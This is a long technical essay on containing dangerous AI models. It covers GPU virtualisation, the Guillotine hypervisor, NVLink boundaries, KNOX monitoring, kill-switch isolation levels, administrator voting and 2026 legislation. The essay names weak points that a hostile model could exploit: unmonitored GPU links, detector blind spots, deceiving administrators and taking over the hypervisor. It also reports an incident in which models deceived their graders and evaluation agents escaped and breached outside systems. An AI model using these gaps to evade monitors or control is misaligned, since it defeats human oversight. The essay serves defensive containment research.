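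SR-IOV can also split a GPU in hardware, as it does a network card. Each guest gets a virtual function, and the host keeps the physical function that manages the card. NVIDIA's vGPU software, which *MaLV-OS* (2025) describes as the best-known product for sharing GPUs among virtual machines, runs alongside the hypervisor. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU divides the card more strictly, giving each part its own memory, cache and computing units. The IOMMU cannot enforce these divisions because they lie inside the card. *PAGE404* (2026) cites papers from 2023 and 2026 that challenge how well the divisions isolate one user from another.

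In the third arrangement, mediation, the host keeps the card and the driver, and the guest has to send its requests to the host. One version, API remoting, intercepts the guest's calls to the GPU software and forwards them. According to *Analyzing GPU Performance in Virtualized Environments* (2024), the intercepting libraries need frequent updates to keep up with changes in that software. Babcock and colleagues made a similar proposal for AI containment in 2017, which was to validate and limit GPU calls to shrink the attack surface.

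| Method | What the IOMMU enforces | Where the driver runs | Code outside the guest that the guest can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passthrough | The card can reach only this guest's memory | In the guest | The card's firmware |
| Hardware splitting | Each virtual function can reach only its own guest's memory | In the guest, with a managing driver on the host | The host's sharing software and firmware that all the guests use |
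| Mediation | The card can reach only the memory that the host assigns to it | On the host | The code that checks requests, then the host's driver and the firmware |

Lin and colleagues showed that an unprivileged GPU program could lead to full control of the host, even with an IOMMU turned on. The result shows the limits of an IOMMU, which has to let the card reach some of the driver's memory and cannot check whether the data there are safe to use. The test used a workstation card and no virtual machine, so it does not show that a guest could escape from a cloud server. The driver memory that the card can reach belongs to the guest under passthrough but to the host under mediation. So although mediation gives the host the most control over requests, it also puts a large and fragile driver on the trusted side.

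### The GPU behind a port

Guillotine uses mediation, so the model reaches a GPU through a port, just as it reaches a disk or network card. Mickens and colleagues do not discuss the GPU driver, but in this design it would have to run on the hypervisor cores and would be part of the trusted computing base. NVIDIA publishes the source code of its kernel driver but not of the firmware or the CUDA user-mode driver, through which programs normally use the card. Formally verifying the hypervisor, as Mickens and colleagues want, would probably require writing a much smaller driver that supports only the operations a model needs.

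The port would have to handle the several kinds of data that a CUDA application sends to a GPU. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez et al., 2025), a study of NVIDIA's security features, lists these as the user's data (including weights), compiled GPU programs, each program's arguments, a description of how to launch it, and the command queues. A hypervisor could check the addresses and sizes in all of these fairly easily.

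The number of requests is a bigger problem. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) built a small test program that imitates a 36-layer model. For each token, the program launches five matrix multiplications per layer and one more for the final scores, or 36 × 5 + 1 = 181 launches. At that rate, a 500-token answer needs about 90,000 launches.

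Nearly all of these launches repeat the same sequence, though, which CUDA lets software record as a "graph" and submit as a single unit. A Guillotine hypervisor could approve one graph in advance and then accept only requests to run it on new input. This would suit inference well, because inference runs one fixed program.

Inspecting requests also does not reveal the model's intermediate values, which stay in GPU memory. Guillotine's private connection for examining a halted model reaches only the memory attached to the model cores, so a detector that needed those values would have to get them through the GPU driver.

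### Who approves GPU programs?

Guillotine's lock on executable pages applies to the model cores. A GPU program passes through those cores as data and becomes code only when it reaches the GPU, so the lock would not stop a model that had taken over the inference engine from submitting a new GPU program. Mickens and colleagues do not say who compiles GPU programs or who decides which ones may run.

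A new GPU program would also weaken the argument that a model cannot measure time. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode restricts some of the GPU's timing and profiling tools to prevent leaks, but Asad and Grunseid could still read a clock on the card for their measurements.

The safest option is probably to allow only a fixed list of GPU programs. The operator would compile them on another machine, and the hypervisor would store them and let the model core choose one by number. This would also keep the compiler out of the trusted base. Many drivers accept GPU programs in an intermediate form and finish compiling them on arrival, which means running a complicated compiler on input that a hostile model may have written. Analysing each program before it runs could allow new programs, but the analyser itself would have to be trustworthy. Gu and colleagues mention Honeycomb, a 2023 research system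 that does this analysis when a GPU application loads.

### Protecting weights in GPU memory

The paper also does not explain how to protect weights once they are in GPU memory. NVIDIA's GPU page tables offer a partial solution because their entries include a read-only setting. In Guillotine, the hypervisor's side would control those tables, so it could make the weights read-only and leave the current conversation's caches writable. This would stop an ordinary GPU program from changing the weights but not from reading and copying them, because the model must read its weights to run. The hypervisor would still need to check what leaves the card.

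### Direct links between GPUs

The GPUs running a large model constantly exchange partial results. In many NVIDIA servers, eight GPUs do this over direct connections called NVLink, joined by NVSwitch chips. This traffic bypasses the CPU, the hypervisor and the IOMMU.

Guillotine requires the hypervisor to monitor every exchange between the model and a device. Taken literally, this rule does not cover transfers between two devices, and Mickens and colleagues don't mention NVLink. If the rule did cover such transfers, every partial result the GPUs exchange would have to go through a hypervisor core, which would defeat the purpose of linking them directly. A workable compromise is to treat a group of linked GPUs as one device, let data move freely inside the group, and have the hypervisor check everything that enters or leaves it.

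The edge then depends on the switches. NVIDIA's guide describes three ways to manage them:

- In full passthrough, the guest receives the switches as well as the GPUs. The hypervisor has to block the links that lead out of the group, filter the guest's access to the switches' registers, and prevent the guest's other devices from reaching the switches.
- In the shared mode that NVIDIA recommends, a separate trusted virtual machine manages the switches, and guests receive only GPUs. It programs the switches to refuse traffic to GPUs outside the guest's group.
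- In vGPU mode, the host manages the switches. NVIDIA's vGPU documentation requires all virtual GPUs that exchange data directly to belong to the same virtual machine.

The shared mode looks best for containment because the guest has no direct control of the switches. But on H100 and later systems, GPUs in the guest send special packets over NVLink to the software that manages the switches. An attacker inside the guest may therefore be able to send input to this trusted software without going through the hypervisor. A containment system would have to treat the software as part of the attack surface.

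Configuration is a risk here too. According to NVIDIA's *High-Speed Fabric Management*, the default partition lets all the GPUs in an NVLink domain communicate, and a domain can span several machines. For older systems, NVIDIA recommends regularly running its tool that reads the switches' routing tables and reports which GPUs can reach each other. The tool does not support the newer B200 servers, so their operators need another way to confirm that GPUs are isolated as intended. Multi-Instance GPU would not help, because a GPU divided this way loses its direct links to other GPUs.

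The number of GPUs the group must include depends on the job. A server with eight B200 GPUs has about 1,460 gigabytes of usable GPU memory, enough to hold the largest Llama 3.1 model, which takes up 810 gigabytes. An operator could put the boundary around that server and allow no direct links out of it.

Training a leading model can take thousands of GPUs in many servers. Network cards in such clusters often read GPU memory directly, a feature NVIDIA calls GPUDirect RDMA. Guillotine forbids such unmonitored transfers. It also bans connections between its hypervisors, which would keep one model from spreading across several of them. The practical choice for a cluster is probably a boundary around the whole cluster, like OpenAI's perimeter, but a model that took over one server would then have fast, unmonitored connections to the rest.

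### Confidential computing protects the guest

Recent NVIDIA GPUs have a confidential computing mode, which works together with a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. Gu and colleagues studied it on the H100. The guest receives the whole GPU by passthrough, and the protection works as follows:

1. The card checks NVIDIA's signatures on its firmware before running it.
2. The guest's driver and a processor on the card agree on a shared secret, from which they derive encryption keys.
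3. A firewall on the card blocks the host from the protected part of GPU memory and from most of the control registers.
4. The card signs a report on its firmware and settings, and the guest compares the report with NVIDIA's reference values.
5. The guest encrypts its data and puts them in a buffer outside its protected memory. The card copies the data from there and decrypts them inside the GPU.

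Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading all 4.2 million positions in the H100's register space from the host. Only 1,042 returned a value other than zero or an error code, but NVIDIA has not published what most of these registers do. The researchers also found that the host could see some information about the driver's commands and might be able to reorder or repeat them, but could not read or forge their contents. They reported their findings to NVIDIA. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) explains that the H100 leaves GPU memory and the links between GPUs unencrypted, and that the next generation, Blackwell, adds encryption for both.

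These features protect the guest from the host. For example, a hospital could run a model on patients' records in a rented data centre without letting the data centre's staff read them. The same features partly help a hostile model, because the guest has full control of the GPU and the hypervisor can no longer read the commands, GPU memory or traffic that Guillotine would inspect.

Some parts of confidential computing are still useful for containment. The signed report can show that a GPU runs the expected firmware, and encrypted links make it harder for a technician to copy the weights by tapping a cable. The operator can still shut the machine down, because confidential computing does not guarantee that the guest will keep running.

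### KNOX

A monitor can avoid the loss of visibility by running inside the protected area with the model. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) does this with Intel's confidential virtual machines and an H100. It is meant for regulatory sandboxes, the controlled environments that the EU's AI Act provides for companies to test AI systems under supervision. The regulator wants evidence of how a model behaved, and the company wants to keep the model's weights secret.

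KNOX splits an agent into a planner model and an executor model. The planner reads the user's request and writes a policy before the work starts. The policy lists the exact sequence of tool calls the task should need, the system calls and files those tools may use, the privacy laws that apply, and the conditions for stopping. The executor then does the work. Only the executor reads web pages, emails and other outside material, which might contain malicious instructions.

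A monitor blocks any tool call unless the tool, its parameters and its place in the sequence all match the policy. Another language model judges whether a disclosure of personal data complies with the law. The monitor cannot track what a tool does while it runs, so Linux restricts the tool's system calls, file access and resource use.

Each action and decision goes into a log whose entries depend on one another. If m_i is a hash of entry i and seq_i is its position, KNOX computes

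c_i = H(c_{i−1} ‖ seq_i ‖ m_i)

where H is a hash function and ‖ joins the values together. Changing, removing or reordering an entry changes the final value, which the hardware signs. Several regulators can then check the log independently without seeing the weights. The signature does not directly prove that the Linux restrictions were in force, a gap that Duddu and colleagues leave for future work.

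The tests of KNOX covered 400 short scenarios with simulated versions of services such as Gmail and Slack, and used three open-weight executors with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

| Check | Violations blocked | Legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls outside the plan | 100% | 100% |
| Disclosures that break privacy law | 81.8–100%, depending on the executor | 90–96% |
| Forbidden system calls, monitor alone | 74% | Not reported separately |
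| Forbidden system calls, monitor and Linux restrictions | 100% | 100% |

KNOX's own checks added less than 1% to the running time, excluding the overhead of confidential computing. The perfect score for tool calls is unsurprising, because a program that allows only exact matches will block everything else. The 74% result for system calls is more informative. The monitor stopped every forbidden system call that came through an ordinary tool request, but only 48% of those made from inside a running tool. The code an agent runs therefore still needs to be isolated, even when its requests are checked.

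Exact matching also limits what KNOX can do, a drawback it shares with Lampson's rule about determining outputs in advance. A coding agent usually chooses its next command after seeing the result of the last one, so a planner could rarely write out the whole sequence of commands beforehand.

KNOX's threat model is the main reason not to treat it as a containment system. It assumes that the attacker controls only the outside material that the executor reads. Duddu and colleagues distrust the host and its hypervisor, but they assume that the planner and executor are standard models from trusted sources. A hostile planner could write a policy that allowed the actions it wanted, and KNOX would produce valid evidence that the agent had followed it. The monitor also shares a virtual machine with both models, so an executor that took over the guest kernel could attack the monitor directly. Airlock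 avoids this weakness by putting its checks in a second virtual machine.

Duddu and colleagues suggest that KNOX could prevent incidents like OpenAI's by denying network access to tasks that don't need it. This would help with many tasks, but if a task needed OpenAI's package service, its policy would have allowed the agents to use that service.

KNOX does not check the requests that the inference software sends to the GPU, so it does not resolve Guillotine's open questions about GPU programs and weights. Its signed log would still help a regulator supervise a Guillotine system. To use the rest of KNOX against a hostile model, an operator would at least have to move the monitor to separate hardware and have a person, or a model the operator had better reason to trust, write the policy.

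## Detection, isolation levels and shutdown

KNOX's monitor can block a forbidden action because a policy lists the permitted ones in advance. Guillotine has no such list. Its hypervisor records what the model does, gives the record to the misbehaviour detector, and tightens the isolation if the detector or the human administrators determine that the model has become dangerous. Isolation therefore tightens beyond the standing restrictions only when they recognise misbehaviour, so a model whose harmful plan looks like ordinary work keeps its existing access.

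### What the hypervisor can observe

Mickens and colleagues want the detector to have a model's activations as well as the port traffic and the contents of a halted core's registers and memory. Activations are the intermediate values a model computes on the way to each token.

Activations may show a problem before it reaches the output. Activation steering alters the calculation as it runs, so that a dangerous answer becomes less harmful. Circuit breaking interrupts a calculation that enters a region linked to harmful answers, and the model gives no answer. Both techniques require access to GPU memory, and researchers must know which activations go with which behaviour.

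The hypervisor can read a halted core's memory, but the contents are a huge collection of numbers. To find a conversation in them, the hypervisor's software has to know how the inference engine arranges its data. A model that had taken over the engine could change that arrangement.

OpenAI relies heavily on a more readable source, the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. The models in the July incident wrote openly in theirs about trying to deceive the programs that graded them. However, Mickens and colleagues cite research showing that this text can misrepresent how a model reached its answer. A model that expected a monitor to read the text would also have a reason to write less.

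An ordinary virtual machine can make an agent harder to monitor. Anthropic found that Claude Cowork's virtual machine shut out customers' security software, so their administrators had to rely on logs read afterwards. Anthropic also notes that if malicious text returned by a tool leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

Guillotine's private connection to the model's memory avoids Cowork's problem. On ordinary hardware, an operator would have to build inspection into the hypervisor from the start so that a hostile guest could not disable it.

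### How much detectors miss

Some alarms don't require judging a model's intentions. Mickens and colleagues give the examples of a hardware error on a hypervisor core and anomalous contents in the model's memory. Most harmful behaviour would be less obvious, and they leave the detector's design to others.

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) presents MODELSHIELD, which looks for malicious code hidden in model files. It traces the system calls caused by a model's operations and compares them with 195 patterns of attack behaviour. It raised no false alarms on an independent dataset, and it found 41 malicious models in a scan of 145,000 across three public platforms. It missed only files whose malicious code did nothing observable during the analysis. A hostile AI could deliberately evade detection in the same way by behaving well until it had a good opportunity.

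According to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026), Anthropic tested a monitor for sabotage by a model, running it ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught eight attacks every time and never caught 20. If it had a 50% chance of catching each attack on each run, the probability of missing a particular attack all ten times would have been (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.1%, and it would probably have caught all 40 at least once. The misses were therefore mostly blind spots, so running the same monitor again would not have helped much, though adding a second monitor that worked differently might have.

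These results come from Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic's newer monitors may be better. Anthropic also says that Claude Code's automatic approval mode stops about 83% of overeager actions before they happen. Catching overeager actions is a different and probably easier task, since an overeager agent is not necessarily trying to hide anything.

### The six isolation levels

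Guillotine's response to an alarm can range from extra logging to the destruction of the building's equipment.

| Level | What happens | Can administrators undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Standard | The model uses its ports under the normal checks | Not applicable |
| 2. Probation | The hypervisor restricts inputs or outputs, records more, or both | Yes, by changing the settings |
| 3. Severed | The hypervisor blocks every port, but the model cores keep their power | Yes, by reopening the ports |
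| 4. Offline | All model and hypervisor cores lose power, and the network and power cables physically disconnect | Yes, by reconnecting the cables and restarting |
| 5. Decapitation | As for offline, but with physical damage to the cables | Only after someone replaces the cables |
| 6. Immolation | Fire, flooding, electromagnetic pulses or other means destroy the cores, cables, cooling and other equipment | No, the operator would have to rebuild |

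The kill switches are the devices that carry out levels 4 to 6. They matter most when the hypervisor itself has failed. At levels 2 and 3, the hypervisor's software blocks the model's ports, so a model that had taken over that software could unblock them, but it could not use the software to reconnect a disconnected cable.

Severed isolation is the most useful level for an investigation because it keeps the model's memory intact and lets investigators send simulated replies to see how the model behaves when its ports appear to work. Going offline is safer, but cutting the power erases main memory, along with any evidence there that the hypervisor has not saved. If the hypervisor is reliable, the operator should probably sever the model, copy its memory and then cut the power, but an operator who suspects the hypervisor should cut the power at once.

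None of the levels can recall data that the model has already sent.

### Who can change the level

Seven administrators control the system through a console. The software hypervisor can move to a stricter isolation level without their approval, but not to a looser one. A fault or a deceived detector could therefore cause an unnecessary shutdown, but could not restore access that the administrators had removed.

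The console and the hypervisor cores also exchange heartbeats, which are regular messages confirming that each is still working. If either side stops receiving them, the system goes offline. This prevents a model from escaping supervision by crashing the console or cutting it off. Heartbeats don't reveal whether a model has taken over the hypervisor, because a compromised hypervisor could keep sending them. Mickens and colleagues don't specify an interval. A shorter interval would limit the time a model could run unsupervised, but would cause more shutdowns from minor faults.

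At least five of the seven administrators must agree to relax the isolation, and a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for cryptographic keys, enforces this. Only three need to agree to tighten it. Suppose a hostile model subverts each administrator independently with probability 0.1. The probability that it subverts at least k of them is

P(k or more) = Σ C(7, i) × 0.1^i × 0.9^(7−i), for i from k to 7

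where C(7, i) is the number of ways to choose i people from seven. For k = 5, the three terms are about 0.00017, 0.000006 and 0.0000001, which add up to roughly 0.02%. For k = 3, the total is about 2.6%.

Five subverted administrators could relax the isolation, and the other two would have too few votes to tighten it. Three could tighten it needlessly and prevent anyone from relaxing it, since only four votes would remain. On these assumptions, an attacker is about 150 times as likely to gain the votes for a needless shutdown as the votes for a release, which is the bias that Mickens and colleagues intend.

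Oddly, the rule lets three administrators destroy the data centre, because immolation counts as a move to a stricter level. Requiring more votes for levels 5 and 6 would reduce safety only slightly, because three administrators could still take the system offline.

A larger problem is that the administrators are not independent. They use the same console and the same detector's reports, and they probably work for the same company. For example, a model that has lost its network port might convince them that a hospital's systems will fail unless they restore the port. If there is a 1% chance that one such deception fools all seven, the chance that five or more are subverted is at least 1%, over 50 times the earlier figure. Adding administrators would not help, because the same story could persuade all of them.

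The vote in Guillotine's design protects against a model that wins over a few administrators, but much less against one that controls what they all see. An operator could make the votes more independent by appointing administrators from different organisations and giving them separate sources of evidence. A compulsory delay before relaxing isolation would also give them time to check urgent claims.

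### Alerts that nobody acts on

Detection also doesn't help if people misread the alert. On 27 June 2026, a security tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research systems. Responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity evaluation, but on-call staff told them they did not need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the compromised package service offline, rebuilt it and resumed the evaluations two days later. The agents reached the internet on 8 July and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI began shutting the evaluation down only after a further alert on 19 July, about three weeks after the first.

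Guillotine's voting rule might not have changed this. Three administrators could have stopped the evaluation, but they would have had no reason to vote to stop it if they thought it was harmless.

OpenAI monitors chains of thought and tool actions, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI's new rules call for staff to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to terminate evaluations automatically if nobody answers the page, which would serve much the same purpose as Guillotine's heartbeats.

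OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is encouraging, although an incident that has already been studied is easier to detect than a new kind. The time limits are also long, given that agents work faster than people. If each step took the full 30 minutes, an agent could continue for an hour after the monitor first detected it. Guillotine's software can respond immediately, which seems better for the milder isolation levels, where a mistake is easy to undo.

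### Copies, false alarms and reluctance

Shutting down one machine does not affect copies of the model on others, and Axios notes that powerful AI systems run across many computers. OpenAI had trouble finding every copy even on its own systems. On 23 July it had reports that all work involving the responsible family of models had stopped, but on 29 July it found and shut down another version that was still running with little traffic. A copy on somebody else's servers would be harder to find and might be beyond the company's control.

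Guillotine deals with this mainly by trying to stop the model from escaping. Axios also describes a 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that would run only with valid authorisation. Such chips could stop a copy that had escaped to another data centre, but the think tank says countries would have to coordinate to put the feature in all the most advanced chips. Until then, an operator's kill switches can stop only the copies whose locations it knows.

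False alarms are a more routine problem. Suppose a service receives a million requests a day, and one is part of a real attack. A detector that wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests will produce about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. Seven administrators could not examine them all carefully, and people who see mostly false alarms tend to stop paying attention. An outsider could also set off alarms deliberately to shut down a competitor's service.

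Graduated levels make a mistake less disruptive, since probation may need to restrict only one port. But Guillotine's levels apply to a whole model, so a suspicious conversation with one user could interrupt the service for everyone. Agent Kill Switch, from Salesforce's MuleSoft, offers finer control. Axios reports that an operator can stop a single request, session or agent, or a company's entire account in an emergency, and that the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. It depends on other services refusing those credentials, so it would be more useful alongside a hypervisor than in place of one.

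Operators may also hesitate to use the strictest levels. A large AI data centre can cost billions of dollars, and few executives would flood one on suspicion alone. A malicious model could therefore try to keep the evidence ambiguous enough to prevent a decision.

This objection is less serious than it sounds, because a machine without power cannot run a model, and immolation adds little beyond that. Destroying the machine mainly prevents people from turning it back on, which would matter if the model had persuaded five administrators or if thieves wanted the weights. An operator who encrypted the stored weights could get much of the same protection by destroying every copy of the key. Reluctance to go offline is more worrying, since it could delay the isolation level that stops the model. Large customers would complain about every interruption, and a company that expected competitors to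 keep running would feel pressure to wait for better evidence.

### Making isolation compulsory

Companies have commercial reasons to avoid strict isolation, so Mickens and colleagues propose a fourth, legal layer. Regulators would specify how to build a Guillotine-class hypervisor and require models that pose a systemic risk to run on one. The EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission request technical documentation and source code for such models, and an inspector could use the code to check that a model was written for Guillotine's interface. The regulator would also issue Guillotine's network certificates and could request attestations.

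Inspectors would look for tampering and verify that the operator was maintaining the equipment for decapitation and immolation. The maintenance check is sensible because an operator might otherwise never find out that its kill switches had stopped working.

The last part of the proposal is a safe harbour, a rule that would reduce a company's legal liability if it followed best practice but its model still caused harm. This would give companies a reason to accept the extra cost of Guillotine. However, a company could buy the approved hardware and still give its model a port to the whole internet, monitored by a poor detector. The safe harbour would therefore need to set standards for port access and detectors as well as hardware.

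Some policymakers reject broad protection of this kind. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) comments on a blueprint that would make developers liable for severe harms with "no blanket safe harbor". The institute sees this liability as the backstop that would give the other obligations consequences, but notes that the blueprint states it only as a principle, without a workable standard.

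Mickens has since emphasized adoption more than technology. In *When AI goes rogue* (2026), a Harvard Gazette interview after the summer's incidents, Mickens says a key challenge is getting AI companies to use the safety mechanisms that researchers have proposed. Mickens also says that society has not agreed on how to balance the speed of AI development against potential harm.

### The law in late 2026

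By early December 2026, no law or official framework appears to have required anything like Guillotine. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the US think tank CSIS, finds an emerging consensus on regulating the most advanced models. That consensus centres on companies adopting and publishing safety frameworks, which could include strict isolation if the company chose it.

Some US state laws count a model's use of deceptive techniques to evade its developer's controls as a critical safety incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The federal draft that the forum compares with them leaves this out. The White House's September agreement with six AI companies is voluntary, and Mascellino (2026) says in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

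The U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is the proposal closest to Guillotine's kill switches. It would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and earned their operators at least $500 million in the previous year. Operators would have to be able to stop such a system from producing outputs, cut off its users and shut it down completely. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order any of these steps and verify compliance through audits or on-site inspections. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

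The bill would also have the department consider a graduated scheme, milder than Guillotine's, that includes slowing the system down, disabling one of its abilities and switching users to a backup or an earlier version. The department would have to weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The bill does not require a particular hypervisor or physical destruction. After an emergency order, the operator would have to preserve the model's weights and its records for investigators, so it could not lawfully flood a data centre that held the only copy.

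The bill would not have covered the incident that drew attention to it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill's definition excludes events during structured testing, and that the bill covers only systems offered to third parties. OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation, and one of the models was unreleased. The bill was still in committee on 26 November.

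Other proposals concentrate on testing and supervision:

- In 2025, a senator introduced a bill in the U.S. Congress under which a federal programme would test advanced systems and develop recommended containment protocols.
- The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members announced in September 2026, would have NIST write guidelines for tracking AI agents and monitoring their actions, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).
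- A framework from Representative Pramila Jayapal would have high-risk systems demonstrate their safety in isolated government facilities, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports. It is not yet a bill.

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three further bills that would let the US government block dangerous models in *The strongest AI bills yet*. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, is closest to Guillotine's inspections. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before internal use or release, and models would have to meet government safety standards. Regulators could in principle include isolation requirements in those standards, but most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

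## Performance and engineering costs

If a law required AI companies to isolate their models, somebody would have to pay for the isolation. Isolation can slow computation, leave hardware idle or duplicated, take up engineers' time, and stop a model from doing useful work. Mickens and colleagues accept that Guillotine would make a model more expensive to operate, but they give no measurements or price for the special processors, so any estimate has to start from systems that share some of Guillotine's features.

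### Slower tool sandboxes

A microVM has to start its own kernel before an agent can run anything in it. Amazon says that Firecracker, its open-source microVM software, starts a microVM in about 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes to the memory the guest uses. A thousand microVMs would therefore add less than 5 gigabytes, which is little for a server, although each guest's kernel and tools need far more than 5 megabytes. An operator can hide the start-up time by keeping some microVMs running in advance, but these take up memory. KVM-Agent's full Ubuntu desktop is one of the heavier options, and Nagashima lists start-up, memory and maintenance among its overheads.

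gVisor avoids a second full operating system but has to handle the container's system calls in software. Maiti (2026), in *Caging the Agents*, describes using it for nine agents at a healthcare technology company. It added roughly 2 to 5 milliseconds to opening a network connection and slowed sequential file reads by about 20–40%. The agents' model took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds to reply, so the connection delay was at most 1% of the wait.

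Abdollahi and colleagues measured Airlock in more detail, on a development board that only approximates the hardware Airlock is meant for. A signal from one virtual machine to the other and back took 9.9 microseconds, compared with 38.5 when the host relayed it. Bulk data moved between the two machines 51–70% more slowly than between two programs inside one virtual machine, but at 4.1 to 13.5 gigabits per second, the link was still faster than the board's 2.5-gigabit network card. File access was at most 14% slower, except when a program forced each small write to disk immediately, which took 2.5 times as long.

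These delays matter less in a complete task. Abdollahi and colleagues ran 12 agent tasks six times each with and without Airlock. Local work took 33% longer, but the average task went only from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. The external ledger raised the average to 95.0 seconds, mainly because each new secure connection waits about a quarter of a second for its log entry. Faster models will make this overhead more noticeable. If the model replied twice as fast, the 5 extra seconds of local work would be about 10% of the task.

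### Slower GPUs

Like Guillotine, confidential computing adds a delay to every request that a CPU sends to a GPU. Its measured overhead is therefore useful here, even though it is designed to protect a guest from its host and Guillotine is not.

*Confidential LLM Inference* found that Llama 2 on an Intel server processor ran 1.8–5.4% slower in an ordinary virtual machine than on the bare machine, and 5.5–10.7% slower in a confidential virtual machine. On a rented H100 GPU, confidential mode reduced the output of the smallest Llama 2 model by 4.4–7.5%. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) tested two other models on a Google cloud machine and found a larger loss of 15–17.5% at fixed request rates.

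Asad and Grunseid help explain why such results differ. In a controlled comparison on newer B200 GPUs, they found that the software affects performance more than the encryption does. Standard software copies each new token back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next one. In confidential mode, the copy can't overlap with that work, so the GPU waits at every step. Modifying the software to move the copy to a separate worker removed most of the performance loss. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from a low overhead figure, but they also report the high ones.

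| Source | Setup | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|
| *Confidential LLM Inference* | Llama 2 with 7 billion weights, one H100 | 4.4–7.5% less output |
| Wang and colleagues | Mistral-7B, one H100, 10 requests a second | 15% less output, first token 22% later |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-30B-A3B, one H100, 5 requests a second | 17.5% less output, first token 28% later |
| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen3-8B, one B200, standard software | 34–39% less output |
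| Asad and Grunseid | Qwen2.5-72B, one B200, modified software | Usually about 1% or less, 6.5% at worst |
| Asad and Grunseid | A model with 229 billion weights, eight B200s, modified software | About 3% less output |
| Asad and Grunseid | Training on eight B200s | Steps 10–13% longer, or 24% with 8-bit numbers |

Most of the remaining overhead on eight GPUs comes from encrypting the traffic between them. Guillotine doesn't need that encryption, so these figures probably overstate the overhead it would have on eight GPUs.

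Overhead also depends on the size of the job. *EnclaveX* (2026) found on the H200, as others had on the H100, that overhead is high for small batches and short inputs and falls as batches and inputs grow. Confidential mode can also make a busy service reach its limit sooner. In Wang and colleagues' test, the larger model peaked at 0.84 requests a second in confidential mode and 1.01 without it. With 32 requests in progress, the median wait for a first token was about 21 seconds in confidential mode and 3 seconds without it, because only the confidential service was saturated. They advise operators to start by reserving 15–25% more capacity, which is a better guide to cost than the average slowdown.

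### An estimate for Guillotine

Guillotine would send every GPU request through a hypervisor core. If generating one token takes *n* requests, each signal takes *s* and each check takes *c*, then the added delay per token is

n × (s + c)

Suppose a token takes 1,000 GPU operations and Airlock's 9.9 microseconds is a reasonable value for *s*. Excluding the time for the checks themselves, submitting the operations one at a time would add 1,000 × 9.9 microseconds, or about 10 milliseconds, per token. A 500-token answer would take about 5 seconds longer. If the inference engine submitted all 1,000 operations as one batch, the delay would fall to about 10 microseconds per token, or 5 milliseconds for the whole answer.

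This estimate depends on several assumptions:

- The number 1,000 is a round figure. Asad and Grunseid's test program needed about 181 operations per token, and a larger model could need more.
- Each operation waits for the previous one's approval. Real software can often send requests ahead while the GPU is busy, which would hide some of the delay.
- The 9.9 microseconds covers only the signal and its reply. It leaves out the check, the GPU driver's work and any copying of data.
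- Airlock's two virtual machines exchange signals through firmware on a small Arm board. Dedicated wires between a server's cores might be faster.

Tests by Asad and Grunseid provide a partial check on the arithmetic. Confidential mode added about 12 microseconds to each GPU submission. A real vLLM server made about 185 submissions per token, which at that rate would add about 2.2 milliseconds, and the measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds. At 1,000 submissions, the same rate would add 12 milliseconds, close to the estimate for Guillotine. The delay per submission rose to about 31 microseconds when they used eight GPUs together, so the true figure could be a few times higher.

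The effect of a 10-millisecond delay depends on how long the service already takes to produce a token. That vLLM server normally took 4.5 milliseconds, so each token would take more than three times as long. A model with 120 billion weights took about 22 milliseconds per token while handling 64 conversations at once, so its time per token would rise by about 45%. The GPUs produce one token for every conversation in each round, so all 64 users would share a single delay.

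Batching removes almost all of the delay, but the hypervisor can then check only which approved sequence is about to run and on what input. It cannot stop the sequence partway or read the intermediate values, as activation steering and circuit breaking require. One compromise is to split the sequence at a few chosen layers. Ten splits would produce 11 submissions and add about 0.1 milliseconds per token, plus the time to read and evaluate the values.

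Judging will probably take more computing power than signalling. OpenAI's monitoring starts with detectors that examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators. OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the inference it covers. Guillotine's detector would probably have a similar overhead.

### Idle and duplicated hardware

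Guillotine duplicates cores, caches and main memory, but in a server for large models these are cheap compared with the GPUs. *Confidential LLM Inference* lists an H100 at about $30,000 and a high-end Intel server processor at $10,710. Eight H100s would cost about $240,000, so a second processor for the hypervisor would add less than 5% to that, excluding its memory.

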